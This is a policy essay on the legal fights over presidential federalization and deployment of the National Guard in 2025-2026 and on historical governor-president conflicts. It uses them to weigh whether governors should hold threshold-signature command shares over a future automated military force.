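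In Illinois, Pritzker said the Defense Department had told him to call up his troops or it would do so itself. He refused, and on 4 October Trump federalized 300 of them. Texas Guard members followed the next day, with their governor's approval. A governor's refusal has little effect if the president can immediately order the same soldiers into federal service.

Judge April Perry blocked the deployment on 9 October, after some of the Texans had briefly guarded a federal building. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, let the soldiers remain in federal service but barred their deployment because it saw too little evidence that protests had significantly impeded federal officers. As a result, the 300 Illinoisans could not carry out the president's mission or serve under Pritzker.

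### Trump v. Illinois

The administration took the Illinois case to the Supreme Court. Until then, most of the argument in all three states had been about facts and deference. Section 12406(3) lets the president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". Both sides had assumed that "regular forces" meant federal civilian officers, such as immigration agents, but Judge Perry studied the statute's history and concluded that the term meant the regular military.

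Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* describes how a brief from Marty Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, then persuaded the justices to ask both sides about this. On 23 December 2025 they refused, by six votes to three, to let the deployment go ahead. The opinion for five of them in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) reasons as follows:

1. "Regular forces" probably means the regular military, so the president may call up the Guard only if he is unable to execute the laws with the military.
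2. That condition makes sense only where the military could legally execute the laws in the first place.
3. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military to do so. The president therefore needs a statute or a constitutional provision that lifts the ban.
4. He had named no such statute. He relied on an inherent power to protect federal staff and property.
5. But the administration also maintained that protecting people and property is not "executing the laws", which is why the Posse Comitatus Act did not apply. In that case a statute about executing the laws does not cover it either.

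Strangely, this means the president has to consider soldiers trained for war before he may turn to the state's own part-time soldiers. According to Just Security, that order made more sense when Congress passed the provision in 1908, because people then thought state militias were badly led and likely to cause bloodshed.

The justices decided only whether to suspend Perry's order while the case continued, and they said only what the law "likely" means. They did not assess conditions in Chicago, and they expressly left open whether courts may review a president's findings.

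Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Like the majority, he read "regular forces" as the military, but he would have ruled only that the president had not yet made the required finding about it. He worried that, under the majority's reasoning, the president presumably could not use section 12406(3) to call in the Guard even if a mob were about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia, the police were outnumbered and the army could not get there in time. He added that the ruling might lead presidents to use regular troops more often.

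Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas, dissented. He objected that Illinois had accepted the civilian meaning of "regular forces" in the lower courts, and that the justices should not rule for it on an argument it had given up. He also read "unable" in its ordinary, looser sense. A lawyer who has to be in another court, for example, tells a judge that she is unable to start a trial that day, although she could physically turn up. By the same reasoning, the president can be unable to enforce the law in Chicago even if he could do so by pulling federal agents from the rest of the country. Justice Neil Gorsuch would also have let the deployment go ahead on the limited record before him, but he asked when, if ever, the Constitution allows the federal government to use the professional military for domestic law enforcement.

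The majority's reasoning concerned the relationship between the president and Congress. It would have applied equally if Governor Pritzker had wanted the troops, although the state would not have sued in that case.

### Newsom regains control

The California deployment was already ending. On 10 December Breyer ordered the administration to stop it and return control of the remaining troops to the governor. The administration had argued that once a call-up was lawful, no court could review its extension, and Breyer wrote that "the only check they want is a blank one". The Ninth Circuit let him end the deployment but suspended the part of his order returning control, so the troops left Los Angeles in December still under the president's command.

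After the Supreme Court's decision, the administration dropped its request to keep the troops. Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom's Control* (2025) reports that Newsom regained command on 31 December, 207 days after Trump's order. Trump announced that he was withdrawing federalized Guard members from Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland, and promised that they would come back, "perhaps in a much different and stronger form". In Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard* (2026), Newsom compares the announcement to a fired man insisting that he quit.

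### The ruling of October 2026

In January 2026 the administration asked the Ninth Circuit to dismiss its appeals in the California case, arguing that the call-up was over and that Illinois had agreed to end its own case in the same way. Its *Defendants appellants reply in support of motion to dismiss* (2026) complains that California would not "take yes for an answer". California wanted a ruling, and its *Plaintiffs appellees opposition to motion to dismiss* (2026) argues that dismissal would deprive lower courts of guidance on questions that were bound to come up again.

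The same three judges who had sided with the president in June 2025 decided the appeal on 23 October 2026. Jennifer Sung, a Biden appointee, and Eric Miller, a Trump appointee, ruled against him, and Mark Bennett, another Trump appointee, dissented. The majority did not let the administration drop the appeal, because the two sides had already briefed and argued it and because a party should not be able to escape an unfavourable precedent by dropping an appeal and then raise the same arguments later. RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), a hostile but detailed account, notes that the majority did not accuse the administration of doing this. The judges did let the administration drop a separate appeal about the extensions.

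The majority followed the Supreme Court on section 12406(3), finding that the administration had not identified any law that would let the military execute the laws in California and so had not shown that the president was "unable" to execute them with the military.

The administration also relied on subsection (2), which covers a rebellion or the danger of one. This required the Ninth Circuit to decide a question that the Supreme Court had not. Sung wrote that a rebellion is a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole. The attacks in Los Angeles were sporadic and came out of protests against one policy. She concluded that the president's claim fell outside even the range of honest judgment that the court had allowed him in 2025. She thought the administration's looser definitions would let a president call up troops against almost any resistance, including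 peaceful protest.

The majority then found that, by exceeding the statute, the president had taken Congress's constitutional power to call out the militia. It also found that his taking control of California's Guard without authority violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government.

The Tenth Amendment may be a weak basis for giving governors a share of command. In June 2025 both sides agreed that California's Tenth Amendment claim would succeed or fail with its claim under the statute. A state therefore has a right to keep its Guard only if the conditions set by Congress are not met, and Congress could loosen those conditions, just as in 1986 it cut back the rule requiring governors' consent. A state would also struggle to claim that the president had taken machines from it if it had never commanded them.

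Bennett thought the court should have let the administration go. The Supreme Court had since changed the law, and he saw no reason to publish a broad opinion on constitutional questions that could wait. Neither RedState's account nor Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports him arguing that the call-up had been lawful.

In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (2026), Somin, a law professor who had criticised the June decision, welcomed the ruling but noted that it had little immediate effect because the deployment had ended months before. The ruling came 503 days after the president's order.

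### The administration's case

The administration had a stronger case than its eventual loss suggests. Federal officers in Los Angeles had been under attack, and the White House blamed local leaders for refusing to stop the riots. Nobody disputes that the president must see that federal law is enforced, or that a state has no right to prevent it. In June 2025, three judges, one of them appointed by President Biden, thought President Trump had probably acted lawfully, and a majority of the panel in the Oregon case followed them. The Supreme Court later ruled against him on a reading of "regular forces" that neither Illinois nor California had proposed at the start.

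The administration also gave the Supreme Court a sensible reason for preferring the Guard to the army. In its brief, quoted by Just Security, it argued that regular soldiers exist to win wars with lethal force, while the Guard traditionally keeps the peace at home and knows the local people. One of Illinois's own witnesses, a retired general, had said that regular soldiers have an aggressive mindset, so a president who sends in the Guard may be choosing the milder option.

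Kavanaugh's courthouse example is the best argument against giving the host governor a veto. If a mob threatened a federal courthouse and the governor sympathised with it, or merely hesitated, the judges inside would have to wait for her to decide. The administration would therefore argue that a governor cannot have the last word on protecting federal officers.

These arguments are weaker for the later months. By autumn the administration was defending a deployment that had outlasted the riots, and in Portland it was relying on wrong information. No court in the three states accepted its claim that courts could not review any of this, an argument that would have applied equally to a president who had invented the riots.

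### What the objections did and what the courts did

Under section 12406, the governors' objections had no direct legal effect. Newsom, Kotek and Pritzker lost command of the affected Guard members as soon as the federal orders took effect.

The objections did matter indirectly, because a governor who objects can sue on behalf of the state. California sued two days after the first order. It had government lawyers and could readily explain what the state had lost, while an ordinary protester would have found it much harder to challenge the call-up itself. Oregon and Illinois moved about as fast, and each state had a court order within six days of its call-up. This is an advantage of having governors who do not depend on the president.

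The administration also treated political resistance as part of the emergency. In its Supreme Court brief, it cited the "strident opposition" of Illinois's leaders as a reason to expect trouble if it sent regular soldiers, and therefore as a reason to send the Guard.

After the first week, whether troops were on the streets depended on the appeals courts. The Ninth Circuit suspended Breyer's order, and the troops stayed in Los Angeles. No appeals court lifted all the orders in Portland or Chicago, and the troops stayed away. The Seventh Circuit ruled against the president even under the deferential standard that the Ninth Circuit had set in June, so different rules do not explain the different results. Los Angeles had seen more violence than the other two cities, which may explain some of the difference, but a governor could hardly have predicted how an appeals court would rule.

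If a host governor shared command, a president who thought the governor's refusal unlawful would have to persuade a judge to override it, whereas in 2025 the states had to persuade judges to stop the president. In Los Angeles, that might have delayed help during the few days in June when officers needed it. But the president would also have needed Newsom's agreement each time he extended the troops' orders, which would have prevented or at least interrupted the months in which he kept them in the city with no emergency to justify it.

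The courts' record also gives only limited reassurance that judges could restrain a president who commanded an automated force. Judges stopped two deployments of a few hundred people each, and the administration mostly obeyed, though it tried to get around Judge Immergut's order within a day. The fastest order took five days. A president attempting a coup with machines might complete it before a court ruled, and could ignore any order that came in time.

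### What is still open

The October ruling concerns a preliminary injunction and binds federal courts only in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, Oregon and seven other western states. A president could call a protest in Texas a rebellion and hope that judges there define the word more loosely. By the start of December 2026 there was no news that the administration had asked for a rehearing, gone to the Supreme Court, or federalized a state's Guard under section 12406 again. Under the usual rules it had until 7 December to ask the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. If it did not, it had until 21 January 2027 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

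The Insurrection Act is a bigger gap, and most of it needs no request from a state. Lawyers generally agree that it lifts the ban in the Posse Comitatus Act, so the reasoning in *Trump v. Illinois* does not rule out its use. Kavanaugh noted that the majority had not addressed it. It is unsettled whether courts can review a president's decision to invoke the Act, and the administration says they cannot. *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (2022), by the Brennan Center's Goitein, calls the Act vague but "not a blank check".

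Just Security finds one obstacle in the majority's logic. The relevant sections of the Act, like section 12406(3), are about enforcing the law. The administration has insisted for years that protecting federal property is not law enforcement, so it would have to abandon that position or risk losing for the same reason as in Illinois. Abandoning it would be embarrassing, but a determined president could do so and order the troops to enforce the law.

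Joshua Braver, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, argues for a stronger limit. He contends that changes to the Insurrection Act over time support broad deference to the president under only one of its four triggers, according to EconoTimes' summary, *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026). No court has adopted his view. McCord's *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (2026) proposes that Congress replace the existing laws with a single statute that contains enforceable limits and gives courts a clear power of review.

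The president also claims an inherent power under the Constitution to use regular troops to protect federal personnel, property and functions. The claim goes back at least to a 1971 Justice Department memorandum by William Rehnquist, who later became chief justice. The majority in *Trump v. Illinois* neither accepted nor rejected it. Just Security reports that Chris Mirasola, a law professor, argues that no such power exists and that, even if it did, Congress has displaced it by giving the work to civilian agencies. The administration made its position harder to defend when it told the justices that using regular soldiers in Chicago would significantly impede immigration enforcement.

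If the claim succeeded, a president could do with the army what the courts stopped him from doing with the Guard, and governors could not object that they had lost troops. Whether it succeeds may be the most important open question for federally owned machines, because Section 12406 would not apply to them and the president's lawyers would go straight to the Insurrection Act or inherent power.

The largest domestic deployment continues in Washington, D.C., which has no governor. The Associated Press's *Hegseth allows National Guard to boost DC patrols with military vehicles* reports nearly 3,100 Guard members there in November 2026, about a sixth of them from the District. The rest came from states whose governors had agreed to send them, so the president has not had to overrule any governor to keep the deployment going. The District sued in September 2025 and won in the lower court, but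 an appeals court was still considering the case, and the Pentagon has authorised the mission until January 2029.

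## Which orders governors would refuse

The three governors who fought President Trump over their Guards in 2025 are all Democrats, and he is a Republican. They may have objected because he was misusing soldiers, or because he was a political opponent. The case for giving governors a share of command depends on their refusing a misuse of automated forces whoever ordered it. If governors refused only presidents of the other party, a president with enough allies in state capitals could do as he liked, and a president trying to protect people from a hostile governor might be blocked.

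### Little Rock, Alabama and Selma

Governor Faubus called out the Arkansas Guard on 2 September 1957, just before Central High School in Little Rock was to admit nine Black students under a plan that a federal court had approved. He said he wanted to prevent violence. His soldiers kept the students out until 20 September, when a federal judge ordered him to stop. The students entered the school on 23 September, but about a thousand people gathered outside and the police removed the students for their safety. The mayor asked Eisenhower for help. The next day Eisenhower federalized the whole Arkansas Guard, about 10,000 people, and sent about 1,000 soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, a regular army unit, who escorted the students into class.

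The paratroopers could have opened the school without the Guard. Federalizing the Guard mainly kept Faubus from using it again. If a single automated force had replaced both the Guard and the army, a host governor's veto would have let him keep the whole force out, and he could again have said he was preventing violence.

Governor George Wallace of Alabama made a similar stand on 11 June 1963, when he stood in a doorway at the University of Alabama to block two Black students whom a federal court had ordered it to admit. President Kennedy federalized the Alabama Guard that day, and Wallace stepped aside when told to by one of its generals, who had been under his command until a few hours earlier. In September Wallace tried to keep Black children out of schools in several cities, and Kennedy federalized the Guard again.

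Part of Wallace's fault in Selma was that he would not use his Guard. On 7 March 1965, Alabama state troopers beat voting rights marchers as they left the town. Ten days later, a federal judge ordered the state to allow the march and protect it. Wallace replied that Alabama could not afford to, so President Johnson federalized nearly 2,000 Guard members and sent a similar number of regular soldiers. A host governor with a veto could have refused to protect the marchers and also stopped the president from protecting them.

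Judge Bybee's exception for states that violate people's rights would cover all of these cases, which suggest that a court could decide when it applies. A federal judge had ruled against the state four days before the president acted in Little Rock, six days before in Alabama and three days before in Selma. A share rule could end a host governor's veto once a federal court finds that her state is defying its orders or violating people's rights. Under that rule, the veto would have ended before each of the three presidents acted. It would not have helped the marchers on 7 March, because no judge had yet ruled in their favour.

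Some other governors of the time behaved better. In September 1956 Governor Frank Clement of Tennessee sent his Guard to Clinton, where a mob was trying to stop Black students from attending the high school. Governor Happy Chandler of Kentucky did the same in Sturgis. In those same weeks Governor Allan Shivers of Texas sent Rangers to Mansfield, where a white crowd was keeping Black students out, but the Rangers did nothing to help the students. All of these governors, like Faubus and Wallace, were Democrats. A rule requiring approval from a majority of governors would probably have let Eisenhower act, since the South was a minority of the 48 states.

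Supporters of shared command also argue that governors will be careful because they must seek votes from the people the machines might harm. Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas won reelection easily in 1958, then closed Little Rock's high schools for a year rather than integrate them. He won three more elections. Many of the Black citizens he had harmed could not vote, and most voters approved of what he did.

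### Kent State

A governor can also misuse her own soldiers, and the best-known case is Kent State. At the end of April 1970 President Nixon announced that American troops were entering Cambodia, and students at Kent State University in Ohio protested. On 2 May somebody burned down a campus building used for training army officers. Governor James Rhodes sent the Guard at the mayor's request. Rhodes was running in the Republican primary for the U.S. Senate, and two days before the vote he told reporters that the protesters were among the worst people in America. On 4 May Guard members fired more than 60 shots in 13 seconds, killing four students and wounding nine. A presidential commission later called the shooting "unnecessary, unwarranted, and inexcusable".

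Rhodes commanded the soldiers, so he needed nobody's approval to use them. Under a 2-of-2 rule he would have needed Nixon's. Nixon would probably have agreed, because the students were protesting against his own decision and he had just described some campus protesters as "bums". Requiring two approvals protects people only from operations that at least one of the two officials is willing to refuse.

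Public opinion was not much of a restraint either. A Gallup poll soon afterwards found that 58% of Americans mainly blamed the students and 11% blamed the Guard. Rhodes narrowly lost the Senate primary, but Ohioans elected him governor again in 1974 and 1978.

### Governors who agreed with the president

In 2025 several Republican governors welcomed troops to their own states, usually to cities with Democratic mayors. The troops served under Title 32, with the governor in command.

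Governor Bill Lee of Tennessee seems to have hesitated before sending the National Guard to Memphis. Truthout's *We've Spent a Year Fighting a Federal Assault on Memphis*, written by an opponent of the deployment, reports that Lee said around 10 September that he did not think Memphis needed the Guard. About a week later he was at the White House with Trump for the launch of the Memphis Safe Task Force, which brought together 31 federal, state and local agencies, and he then sent Guard members to join it. The Tennessee Court of Appeals' opinion in *Mayor Lee Harris et al. v. Governor Bill Lee et al* (Judge Bennett, 2026) notes that the court record contained no written request to Lee from the federal government and no written order from him. Giving governors a share of command would at least leave a record of who approved what.

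Seven state and local officials sued Governor Lee over the National Guard's deployment to Memphis. In November 2025 a Tennessee judge sided with them because the Guard's work there did not fit any of the emergencies for which state law lets a governor call it out, according to JURIST's *Tennessee court temporarily blocks National Guard deployment to Memphis*. She suspended her order while the state appealed, so the troops stayed.

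The appeals court reversed her ruling in April 2026 without deciding whether the deployment was lawful. It held that these officials had no standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of injury that would let them sue. Six were members of legislatures or councils that had not authorised them to sue, and the seventh, the county's mayor, mostly described harm to the county. Under state law a city council may ask the governor for Guard troops, but the officials could not point to any power to stop him from sending them. They warned that nobody could object if he sent tanks down Beale Street. The judges replied that somebody else might have standing but did not say who. Neither side had taken further action by 20 October 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Harris v. Lee*.

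Governor Newsom could sue the president for California two days after the call-up, but the people who objected in Memphis had to sue their own governor, and they never got a final ruling. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, welcomed the result and said that an elected official who disagrees with the operation has no right to "veto the Governor" by going to court (Tennessee Attorney General's office, *Tennessee Attorney General Wins Appeal on Key Legal Issue*, 2026).

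In July 2026 Guard troops on the Memphis Safe Task Force shot and killed Tyrin Johnson, 20. The authorities first said he had turned towards the soldiers holding a gun, but an autopsy found the bullet had entered his back, according to Miguel (2026), in *Guardia Nacional deja el Memphis Safe Task Force*. Nobody had been charged by late August, by which time the Guard had left the task force.

In September 2025 Governor Jeff Landry of Louisiana himself requested up to 1,000 Guard members at federal expense, citing high violent crime in New Orleans and other cities and a shortage of police. Castanet's *Trump says National Guard will be sent to New Orleans* reports that the city had 266 murders in 2022 but 97 by early November 2025, which put it on course for its fewest in nearly 50 years. On 23 December, minutes after the Supreme Court ruled against the president over Chicago, Landry announced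 that he was sending in the Guard (Lonsdorf, *SCOTUS rules Trump can't send National Guard to Chicago without governor's permission*).

About 350 troops arrived for the New Year, and 120 stayed until the end of August. They made more than 4,000 patrols and assisted with 171 arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Louisiana National Guard ends deployment in New Orleans after eight months* (2026). Mayor Helena Moreno, a Democrat, opposed the deployment at first but later thanked the soldiers. An attacker had driven into a crowd on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day 2025 and killed 14 people, so she had a reason to want some troops there. A governor who agrees with the president is therefore not always helping him misuse troops. Still, Landry's account of the crime rate was at least as political as any refusal by a Democrat.

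Governor Greg Abbott of Texas helped the president outside his own state. When Trump wanted more troops for Chicago in October 2025, Abbott said publicly that he had authorized the president to call up 400 members of the Texas Guard. Trump did not legally need Abbott's permission, because he was federalizing them under Title 10, but Abbott's support let the administration present the operation as something states wanted. Abbott had also agreed to let his Guard members act as immigration officers under federal supervision, an arrangement that *Protecting the Integrity of the National Guard* (Finkelstein 2025) describes.

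Kevin Stitt, the Republican governor of Oklahoma who chaired the National Governors Association, objected to sending Texas National Guard troops to Chicago. He said Oklahomans would have been furious if Illinois had sent troops to their state while Joe Biden was president.

### Lending troops for use in Washington

A governor who agrees with the president can also lend him troops for use in a place that has no governor. The law behind these loans is section 502(f) of Title 32, and they work as follows:

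1. The president or the defense secretary asks a governor for troops.
2. The governor considers what the mission involves, whether she can spare the soldiers and whether her state's law allows the work. If she agrees, she issues the orders.
3. The soldiers go to Washington without being federalized, so they may help the police.
4. Nobody in the District of Columbia has to consent, not even its elected mayor.

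The first Trump administration did this in June 2020 over the objection of the District's mayor, Muriel Bowser. In a letter to her, Attorney General William Barr said the borrowed soldiers' mission included controlling crowds, detaining people temporarily and making brief searches. No president had previously used section 502(f) to respond to civil unrest.

Joseph Nunn, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, argued in a 2024 Lawfare essay that the administration had misread the law. He points out that section 502 is mostly about training requirements, and he doubts that Congress would have hidden in it a power to use soldiers as police for any purpose a president and one willing governor might choose. Lawfare's website also carries Voss's running record of deployments, *Tracking Domestic Deployments of the U.S. Military*.

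He also argues that the Constitution would forbid such a loan if the District of Columbia were a state. In the terms of *Perpich*, a soldier under Title 32 wears her state hat, so she exercises her own state's authority, whoever pays her. That authority ends at the state's borders, so Ohio cannot send its soldiers to police Oregon without Oregon's agreement, even if the president asks it to. On this view, the governor of any state can in effect veto a loan of soldiers into it, but the District and other places that are not states have no such veto.

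The second deployment began in August 2025, when Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington. Within a month, 2,300 soldiers from the District and eight states were there. In November a gunman attacked two members of the West Virginia Guard near the White House, killing one, and the administration called for 500 more troops. By December, 11 states were contributing troops, all of them led by Republicans. On 4 August 2026, more than 4,600 military personnel from the District and 24 states and territories were in the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Washington grapples with a National Guard deployment extended until 2029* (2026). The Defense Department expects the extension into 2029 to cost about $1.4 billion.

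Voss explains that the administration has also widened its legal claim. Executive practice had usually treated section 502(f) as a power to put soldiers on duty, so the government needed another law to authorise their missions. The administration now argues that the section also authorises the missions themselves. Under that reading, the president's request would be enough to authorise almost any mission, as long as a governor agreed to it.

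The District sued in September 2025, arguing that the troops were doing police work and that local law lets the president call out its Guard only for a riot or similar violence. Judge Jia Cobb ruled in its favour on 20 November. She accepted that the president could protect federal functions and property, but held that he could not deploy the District's Guard against crime as he saw fit or bring in troops from other states to do it. She delayed her order so that the administration could appeal, and three appeals judges unanimously suspended it on 17 December.

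The appeals judges thought the president would probably win, because the District is a creation of Congress and not a sovereign state. They did not decide whether the troops were unlawfully enforcing the law (Los Angeles Times, *Trump's National Guard deployment in Washington can continue for now*, 2025). But they called sending one state's Guard into another state that had not consented "constitutionally troubling" (quoted in KIOS, *Federal court says troops can stay in D.C*, 2025). That supports Nunn's view of the states and leaves Washington as the exception.

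A different panel of the same court heard the full appeal on 14 October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by the start of December. Its three judges, all appointed by Democratic presidents, began by asking whether there was any limit on a president's power to call up the Guard in Washington. Judge Cornelia Pillard then asked why the arrangement did not amount to federalization, which would bring in the Posse Comitatus Act. Either answer is difficult for the administration. If governors really command the soldiers they lend, they are policing a city that did not elect them, and if the soldiers really answer to federal officials, they should come under the same limits as any other federal soldiers. The District's strongest evidence of federal control may be that the Army secretary was in charge of the troops in 2025.

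The Associated Press' *Appeals court will hear arguments on Trump's National Guard deployment* (2026) quotes two legal scholars on the case. William Banks, a law professor at Syracuse University, thinks the District has only a slim argument based on its right to govern itself, because the president has so much discretion there. Margaret Hu of William and Mary Law School sees a weakness in the administration's case, since a deployment with no clear end is hard to justify as a response to an emergency. The losing side will almost certainly ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

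Loans of Guard troops would be a bad model for protecting the capital from an automated force, because a president can still borrow troops from 20 governors when the other 30 refuse. A share rule for Washington would have to count the refusals.

### Party and refusal

The table sets out the main cases of 2025 and 2026 by party.

| Place | Governor and party | Response to the president | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
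| California | Gavin Newsom, Democrat | Objected and sued | Troops in Los Angeles for about six months |
| Oregon | Tina Kotek, Democrat | Objected and sued | Courts kept troops off the streets |
| Illinois | JB Pritzker, Democrat | Refused and sued | Courts kept troops off the streets |
| New Mexico | Michelle Lujan Grisham, Democrat | Refused to lend her Guard for immigration enforcement | Used the Guard to help local police instead |
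| Vermont | Phil Scott, Republican | Refused to send troops to Washington | Other states sent them |
| Tennessee | Bill Lee, Republican | Agreed to a deployment in Memphis | Guard there until August 2026 |
| Louisiana | Jeff Landry, Republican | Asked for a deployment in New Orleans | Guard there until August 2026 |
| Texas | Greg Abbott, Republican | Supported sending his Guard to Illinois | Courts kept nearly all of them off the streets |
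| Washington, D.C. | None | The District's attorney general sued | Troops still there |

Every Democratic governor in the table refused, and every Republican except Scott agreed. But eight governors are too few to prove much, and they all dealt with the same president. He sent troops over governors' objections only to states run by Democrats, and the administration had good reason to ask its allies for help first. The cases can't show whether Democratic governors would refuse a Democratic president who did the same things.

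Earlier disputes suggest that party matters under Democratic presidents too. The governors who backed Abbott against President Biden at Shelby Park were all Republicans, and so were those who resisted Biden's requirement that Guard members get vaccinated against Covid-19. The four governors who declined to send troops to Washington in 2020 were all Democrats, and Phil Murphy of New Jersey was the only Democrat who agreed.

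Republican governors have sometimes refused a Republican president. In June 2018, when the Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents, Governor Charlie Baker of Massachusetts cancelled plans to send a Guard helicopter to the Mexican border, and Governor Larry Hogan of Maryland recalled one that was already there. Baker, Hogan and Scott of Vermont all led states that usually vote for Democratic presidents, so refusing was less politically risky for them at home than it would have been for Lee or Landry. Hogan did send troops to Washington in 2020, however. In a national vote on a domestic operation, a president of their own party could count on these governors least.

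Governors of both parties have also acted together when a law threatened all governors' powers. In 2006 a Republican Congress made it easier for the president, also a Republican, to use troops at home in emergencies. Governors of both parties objected, and Congress repealed the change in early 2008. In 2024 nearly all governors opposed transferring Guard units to the Space Force. Governors may therefore defend their share of command more reliably than they use it. A Republican governor might fight a bill to abolish her share and still approve nearly every operation that a Republican president proposed.

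### Opponents and accomplices

Just Security's *Governors and State Administration* argues that governors can resist a president because they act quickly, direct state agencies, command troops and have the public's attention. The same qualities make them useful to a president they support. The essay warns that they can become his "powerful accomplices", and that a president with authoritarian aims could do more with their help than alone.

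The essay still argues that resistance by governors is worth having, and accepts the risk of collaboration in order to make resistance possible. Its author is also somewhat reassured by the courts, since a governor who helps a president exceed his powers is more likely to be breaking the law than one who opposes him. The Memphis case weakens that argument. A Tennessee judge thought the deployment broke state law, but the troops stayed for months because the officials who noticed the problem were not the right people to bring a suit.

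Refusals by some governors did make a difference. Talking Points Memo's *DC Still Flooded With National Guard* observed that when the president gave up on deployments to Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland, troops remained in Memphis and New Orleans, where governors had welcomed them. Memphis and New Orleans also have Democratic mayors, but their governors sided with the president. A host governor's veto over automated forces would leave the same gap, because many of the cities most likely to protest against a Republican president are in Republican states. A rule that depended on a threshold number of governors from across the country could protect Memphis even if its own governor approved the deployment.

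The argument about accomplices is weaker against command shares than against the Guard. Abbott added to what the president could do by offering him soldiers, whereas a governor with a command share can offer only her approval. If every governor approved every order, the president would have the same control over the machines as if governors had no shares. An ally's approval might make an abuse look respectable, but it would not give the president a bigger force.

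If a governor like Faubus has a veto, people can be worse off than if governors had no share in command, because he can stop a president from protecting them. Supporters of shared command therefore have more to fear from a governor who refuses for bad reasons than from one who approves for bad reasons. This is a reason to count many governors' votes rather than give the host governor a veto.

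## What changes when the force is automated

So far, governors and presidents have competed for the obedience of people. When Eisenhower federalized the Arkansas Guard, its soldiers obeyed him because they accepted that the law had made him their commander. A machine would accept orders from a new commander only if somebody changed the keys or software that control this. The Guard's history is therefore a fair guide to how politicians would behave, but a much weaker guide to what would happen once they gave an order.

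### How a threshold key works

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses simple algebra instead of locks.

Take the president and the governors of Ohio and Oregon under a 2-of-3 rule, and suppose the secret key is the number 7. A dealer picks another number at random, here 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing each result by 11 and keeping only the remainder. Each holder gets one point on the line:

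- The president gets f(1) = 10.
- Ohio's governor gets f(2) = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- Oregon's governor gets f(3) = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which the dealer gives to nobody. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out the secret. The president and Ohio find a change of −8, from 10 to 2, which is 3 modulo 11. The line therefore rises by 3 at each step, and one step back from 10 is 7. Ohio and Oregon also find a rise of 3, from 2 to 5, and two steps back from 2 is −4, or 7 modulo 11. The president and Oregon find a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, which is again 3 per step and gives 7.

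One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through Ohio's point, and all eleven are equally likely. If the shares were ordinary whole numbers instead of remainders, Ohio's would be 13, and its governor would know that the secret was odd, because the line adds an even number to the secret by x = 2.

For a rule that needs 26 approvals, the dealer uses a curve that takes 26 points to determine. Real systems also replace 11 with a prime number more than 70 digits long, so that nobody can try every possible key. If any 26 of the 50 governors can approve an order, a spy who steals 25 shares can't use them, and the governors can still approve orders after losing 24.

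Shamir also showed how to give important people extra shares. In his example, a company's president holds enough shares to act alone, which is what governors' shares are supposed to prevent the U.S. president from doing. A rule that requires approval from both the president and a number of governors is easier to build with two keys. The president holds one, the governors split the other, and the machines act only on orders authorized with both.

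### Orders that enough holders have signed

Shamir's method has a drawback for military use, because somebody has to combine the shares and anyone who sees the recovered key can use it again without asking the other holders. In Shamir's example, three company executives put their cards into a device that rebuilds the signing key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. An army could not safely rely on such a device unless everyone trusted whoever built it.

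Threshold signatures avoid the problem because nobody ever assembles the key. A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but the public key can't be used to sign. Each machine would store only the public key, so an enemy who captured one machine could not use its key to command the others. A signature is also valid only for the exact message signed, so an official who changed "Portland, Oregon" to "Portland, Maine" in a signed order would invalidate the signature.

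Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one such method in enough detail for programmers to build it. In outline:

1. Each participating holder generates fresh random numbers and sends out a commitment, which fixes the numbers without revealing them.
2. Each holder uses her share, her random numbers and the text of the order to compute a partial signature.
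3. A coordinator combines the partial signatures into one.

A machine checks the governors' combined signature just as it would check one person's. That keeps the machine simple, but the signature does not show which governors approved the order. Voters who want to hold them to account at the next election would need a separate record.

The protocol does not cover how to create the key. An appendix describes a trusted dealer who makes it and hands out the shares, but such a dealer could secretly keep a copy. A method in which the holders generate the key together would be better for governors, because the key would never exist in one place.

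The technology is usable but still maturing. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) invite cryptographers to submit methods to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal cryptographic standards. The call is a step towards future recommendations, and NIST was still holding preview talks on proposed submissions in October 2026. FROST's signatures would also be vulnerable to a large quantum computer, and NIST plans to stop allowing its own standard signatures of that kind by 2035, so a force built in the 2030s would need a different method. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026), a technical paper written with drones in mind, reports that group signing can be practical on small devices, with security that does not depend on an attacker's computing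 power.

### Refusing before the act

In June 2025, soldiers were in Los Angeles before a judge ruled on their deployment. If the force had been automated and had needed a threshold signature to deploy, the machines would have stayed in their hangars until enough key holders had signed. A governor who was asleep, undecided or waiting for her lawyers would have had the same effect as one who refused.

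A judge hears both sides, gives reasons that bind later officials, and can examine what soldiers did. She can also order a governor to stop obstructing, as a federal judge ordered Faubus to do. A governor's key can do none of this, and it works just as well when the governor is in the wrong.

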